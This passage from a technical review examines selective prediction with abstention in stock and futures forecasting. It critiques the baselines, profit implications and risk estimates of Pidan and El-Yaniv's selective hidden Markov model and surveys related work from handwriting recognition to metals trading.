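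The adjustment can remove much of a model's apparent advantage. *S&P 500 Stock Price Prediction Using Technical, Fundamental and Text Data* (2021) applied it to a model by Yu and Yan that predicted the next day's close with 58.07% accuracy from 2010 to 2017. The index rose on 54.59% of those days, so the model's advantage was 3.48 points over always predicting a rise, compared with 8.07 points over 50% accuracy. In Chen's test, always predicting a rise was right 52.57% of the time, and one of the three tree-based models beat it by a quarter of a point.

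Abstention complicates the baseline further, because the share of up days varied from year to year. A person who always predicted a rise but made no predictions in 2007 and 2008 would have had an error rate of 43% at about 50% coverage. Predicting only in 2010 would have lowered the error rate to 42% at 25% coverage. The risk-coverage curve would therefore show error falling with coverage, even if the person could not tell up days from down days within a year. Nobody could have known in advance which years to choose, and the differences between the years may be due to chance. In a comment on Coker's figures, Alex Castaldo calculated a standard error of 3.1 percentage points for a single year and found the shares for 2003 to 2012 consistent with a constant 54%.

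An sHMM could benefit in the same way if most of its accepted predictions were "up" and happened to fall in 2009 and 2010. Ruling this out would require the number of accepted days in each year, the share of "up" predictions among them, and the share of those days on which the index rose, which would be the right baseline at each level of coverage.

### From accuracy to profit

A lower error rate does not necessarily mean a higher profit. In 2008 the index rose as often as it fell and still lost almost 40%. In *The Ups & Downs of the Stock Market*, Schreft and Bold (2010) examined 40 years and found that the market's performance in a year had little relation to that year's exact mix of up and down days.

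Chan ran into this problem when he experimented with the indicators from Rao and Hong's report. He improved the accuracy somewhat, but the model was still far from a good Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. A model that is right 55% of the time still loses an average of 0.01% per prediction if it gains 0.8% when right and loses 1.0% when wrong.

Pidan and El-Yaniv did not model trading costs either. If every move were 1%, a model with a 45% error rate would earn 0.10% per trade on average before costs. Paying 0.05% to enter each position and 0.05% to leave it would cancel that gain. Abstaining reduces total trading costs, but it also reduces the opportunities to profit. At the strictest bound, the refined sHMM would trade on about 33 days a year. Chalkidis and Savani later measured the trading results of selective prediction directly.

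### Why a state's record is a poor guide

The sHMM works only if its visit rates and state risks are similar on the training days and the test days. Pidan and El-Yaniv plotted the differences between the two periods. The differences in visit rate were concentrated around zero, so visit rates carried over well. The differences in state risk were also symmetric around zero but far more spread out. Pidan and El-Yaniv call these noisy risk estimates a major bottleneck in reaching lower error rates, and attribute the noise partly to the difficulty of the problem and partly to their simple estimation method.

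Much of the spread may come from noise in the test estimates. A state's risk is estimated only from the days spent in that state, whereas its visit rate is estimated from every day. A state with a visit rate of 0.1 has about 200 training days, so the standard error of its estimated risk is 3.5 percentage points. In a 50-day test window, it has about five days, and the standard error rises to 22 points. Pidan and El-Yaniv do not specify whether they measured the differences window by window. If they did, the plot would show a wide spread even if every training estimate were perfect.

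Still, an error of 3.5 points in training is serious when the states differ by only a few points. Suppose two states have true risks of 0.46 and 0.49, and the model visits each for 200 training days. The estimated risks would be in the wrong order about 27% of the time, and the model would then reject the better state first.

Pidan and El-Yaniv note that overestimates of a state's risk often compensate for underestimates. That may be true across all the states, but the model keeps the states with the lowest estimates, and some of those are low by luck. If ten states all had a true risk of 0.48 and 200 training days each, the lowest estimate would be about 0.43 on average. A user who kept only that state would expect 43 errors in 100 predictions and get about 48. The published curves avoid this bias because they are based on errors from later days, but a user who chose a rejection bound from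 the training risks would expect too few errors.

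## Applied work on abstention before and after 2011

### Handwriting, support vector machines and genes

Before 2011, most applied work on abstention added a version of Chow's rule to an existing classifier. Alessandro Koerich did this with HMMs in *Rejection Strategies for Handwritten Word Recognition* (2004), using a system that read city names on real postal envelopes. The system had an HMM for each character and joined these into a model of each name on a list of up to about 80,000. It then calculated how well each name fitted the handwriting and scaled the results to probabilities that summed to one.

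Koerich compared five thresholds for rejecting the top-ranked name. The best used the gap between the probabilities of the top two names, much as the ambiguity model uses the gap between two log-likelihoods. (As printed, the rule accepts a name if its probability is at least a given fraction of that gap. The top-ranked name always meets this condition, so the experiments presumably compared the gap itself with a threshold.) Rejecting 30% of the words raised accuracy on the rest from about 78% to 94%.

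These figures imply that the system had misread about 59% of the rejected words. A model that predicts rises and falls cannot gain as much from abstaining, because if it were wrong on 59% of an identifiable group of days, the user could reverse its predictions. If a model has an error rate of 47% and rejects 30% of days, on which it does no better than a coin toss, its error rate on the remaining days falls only to 45.7%.

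Two of the other thresholds depended on the name. One was the average probability the system had given that name when reading it correctly in training. Both did badly, which Koerich attributed to a shortage of examples. With 12,023 training words and a vocabulary of 85,092 names, most names never appeared in training. The sHMM also relies on past records, but it has only a few states, so each state's record covers hundreds of days.

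Support vector machines give each case a score instead of a probability, so Chow's rule does not apply directly. *Reducing the Classification Cost of Support Vector Classifiers through a ROC-based Reject Rule* (Tortorella, 2004) sets the abstention thresholds from the classifier's ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off moves. The rule chooses the thresholds with the lowest expected cost, and it performed well on several data sets. A trader using it would have to assign costs to errors and abstentions, whereas Pidan and El-Yaniv's user only sets a limit on abstentions.

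In *Classification with Reject Option in Gene Expression Data*, Hanczar and Dougherty (2008) argued that a medical classifier may be more useful if it classifies only the cases on which it is accurate enough. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) compared classifiers by plotting accuracy against the share of cases rejected, which is another form of the risk-coverage curve. The best classifier can change with the rejection rate.

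### From a fixed rule to an adjustable one

In the nearest predecessor to the 2011 paper, *Hidden Markov Model Approach to Classify and Predict the Sign of Financial Local Trends* (2008), Bicego, Grosso and Otranto trained one HMM on rising trends and another on falling ones. They reported encouraging results on several financial indexes.

According to Pidan and El-Yaniv, this classifier accepted only "reliable" trends, defined as 15-day sequences ending in five rises or five falls in a row. If rises and falls were independent and equally likely, one sequence in 16 would qualify, so coverage would be about 6%. The user could change the coverage only by changing the definition, which did not depend on the classifier's accuracy on the sequences it accepted.

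Pidan and El-Yaniv made the share of rejected days adjustable and used the data to determine which days to reject. The ambiguity model did this with a conventional confidence threshold, while the sHMM used hidden states, which was a new approach.

### Twitter mood and deep networks

Pidan and El-Yaniv expected better results from richer models with more information, such as the prices of related indices. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Boosting Financial Trend Prediction with Twitter Mood Based on Selective Hidden Markov Models*, added the mood of Twitter users. To measure several moods in a large collection of tweets, they expanded a word list based on the Profile of Mood States, a psychological questionnaire. They then used Granger causality analysis, which tests whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another, to look for the mood that best predicted the index. An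 extended sHMM combined that mood with the index to predict the next day's trend.

Huang and colleagues reported that their model outperformed the best existing methods and gave users control over its predictions. But using any of the test days to choose the best of several moods will make a mood that matched the index by luck look like a good predictor. The same four researchers and two others later used deep networks in *Exploiting Twitter Moods to Boost Financial Trend Prediction Based on Deep Network Models* (2016).

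El-Yaniv's later work on abstention moved to deep networks. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv published a method for adding abstention to a network that is already trained. The user sets a maximum error rate and a small probability, δ, of exceeding it. The method ranks a set of labelled cases by the network's confidence, usually the probability it gives to its predicted class. To keep coverage as high as possible, it then searches for the lowest confidence threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate still meets the target. This reverses the 2011 approach, which sought the lowest risk under a limit on rejections. Their SelectiveNet, published in 2019, learns to predict and to reject in the same training process.

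Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantees, the 2017 guarantee does not apply to market data. Even if it did, it would be hard to use at the error rates typical of market forecasts. With δ at 0.001, an observed error rate of 45% on 1,000 accepted cases would support a guarantee only that the true error rate is at most about 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

### Trading metals futures

*Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021) applied the 2017 method to futures on gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium. Its classifiers predicted whether a price would rise or fall over the next 30 minutes, using data from February 2011 to May 2019. Chalkidis and Savani tested four types of classifier, each with four sets of inputs, in a walk-forward scheme with six-month test periods.

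Abstention raised accuracy in all 16 combinations, by between 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points, at coverage of 37% to 63%. The results with the largest set of inputs show how little this settled about profit. The Sharpe ratios below allow for slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) of 0.3 ticks per contract, where a tick is the smallest price step:

| Classifier | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage | Sharpe ratio without abstention | Sharpe ratio with abstention |
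|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.47% | 55.85% | 47% | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 52.45% | 54.29% | 42% | −0.75 | −0.41 |
| Feed-forward network | 52.55% | 54.20% | 49% | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Recurrent network | 53.66% | 56.52% | 38% | −0.69 | −0.43 |

The recurrent network had the highest accuracy of all 16 combinations but still lost money. Abstention improved the Sharpe ratio in 13 of the 16, but only seven of the selective strategies made a profit, compared with two of those that always traded.

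The recurrent network's rejected predictions would have been right about 51.9% of the time, so abstention removed many predictions that were slightly better than chance. Abstention can also add trades, because Chalkidis and Savani's strategies held a position until the prediction changed. If a classifier predicts a rise, abstains, and then predicts a rise again, the selective strategy sells and buys back, while the non-selective strategy holds.

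They also tried a third class, "flat", for small price moves. Abstention raised accuracy again, in two cases to 63%, but these figures cannot be compared with those for rises and falls alone. With the simplest inputs, about half of all moves were flat, and three of the four classifiers without abstention were less accurate than a rule that always predicted "flat".

Most gaps between accepted predictions lasted between 30 minutes and two and a half hours, so the classifiers did not abstain for long periods. This bears on the concern that a selective model's low error rate may come from a few favourable years.

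Chalkidis and Savani wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored selective classification for designing trading strategies. They do not cite the 2011 paper, which measured forecasting errors but did not test a trading strategy.

### A second model to predict the errors

Fifteen years after the stock-index test, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues still called reject options underexplored in forecasting in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026). They train a second model to predict the first one's errors, an alternative to the sHMM's noisy estimates of state risk.

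They first run the forecasting model at many past dates and record the size of its errors. They convert each error into a percentile within its own series, which makes errors on different series comparable. The second model, built from decision trees, learns to predict this percentile from features of the recent data, such as trend and seasonality. It can therefore reject a case before the forecasting model makes a forecast.

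Inácio and colleagues tested this on monthly and quarterly series from three standard collections, with two neural networks as forecasters. In one test, they trained the second model on the M1 collection of monthly series and adapted it to monthly tourism data. Rejecting about 40% of one network's tourism forecasts cut the average percentage error from 28.8% to 21.5%. A perfect ranking of the errors would have cut it to 17.2%. Rejecting the forecasts with the widest prediction intervals, a common measure of uncertainty, raised the average error to 32.5%.

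Next-day direction would give the second model much less to learn from. When Inácio and colleagues tested that model on the collection it was trained on, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual error percentiles. A forecast of direction is either right or wrong. Suppose the true probability of an error is about one half and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even that exact probability would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the actual errors. A second model might still improve on the sHMM's estimates, because it could learn from all 2,000 training days instead of estimating each state's risk separately.

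Xie and Alsinglawi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, reject forecasts that break the usual relations between variables, such as electricity loads that normally move together. The benefit depended heavily on the forecasting model. On one data set, at 50% coverage, abstention lowered the squared error by 24% with one model and raised it by 26% with another. For these results, they set the thresholds on the test data. When they used earlier validation data instead, some thresholds accepted no test forecasts, missing the target coverage by far more than any result in Pidan and El-Yaniv's coverage table.

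### When to stop trading altogether

Sanderink's *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) studies a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks exposed to artificial intelligence by expected return over the next 20 trading days. A test strategy buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and bets against the ten lowest. Sanderink separates the decision whether to trade at all from the decision to limit particular stocks.

For the first decision, a gate scores the model mainly on how well its recent rankings matched the outcomes, and the strategy holds cash when the score is too low. The sHMM also relies on past performance, but measures it separately for each hidden state. The gate allowed trading on 1,171 of 2,218 days. By Sanderink's measure, the model worked on 80% of those days, compared with 66% of all days and half of the days when the gate stopped trading.

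These figures may overstate how well the gate works. The definition of a good day seems to use the latest outcome known on that day, which also enters the gate's score. If so, the gate is partly predicting one of its own inputs. The outcomes also take 20 trading days to arrive, so the gate reacts late. When the rankings began to fail in March 2024, the gate's score was still normal, and it did not stop trading completely until May.

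Sanderink compared the gate with a rule based on the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility. Given one good day and one bad day, the gate's score identified the good one 71% of the time and the VIX rule 45%. The VIX rule did worse than chance because it treated high volatility as bad for the model. A method that learned from past errors, as the sHMM does, could have reversed the rule and been right 55% of the time. From 2024 onwards, however, the VIX barely helped to distinguish good days from bad ones, even with the rule reversed.

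For individual stocks, a second model predicts how far each stock's actual rank will be from its predicted rank. Reducing every position in proportion to this predicted error worked badly, because the largest predicted errors tended to occur in stocks at the top and bottom of the ranking, the ones the strategy trades. Sanderink therefore reduces only the positions in the 15% of stocks with the largest predicted errors, by 30% each.

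The gate did not raise the Sharpe ratio. In the main comparison, the ratio for the whole period was 2.73 without the gate and 1.88 for the full policy, which includes both the gate and the limits on stocks. From 2024, the figures were 1.65 and 0.93. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give 0.88 and 0.32 for the full policy, without explaining the difference.) Sanderink warns against comparing the two directly, because the gated strategy earns nothing while it abstains. But a trader who used the gate would also earn nothing during those periods.

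Neither Sanderink nor Inácio and colleagues cite the 2011 paper, although both cite El-Yaniv's work with Wiener and with Geifman.
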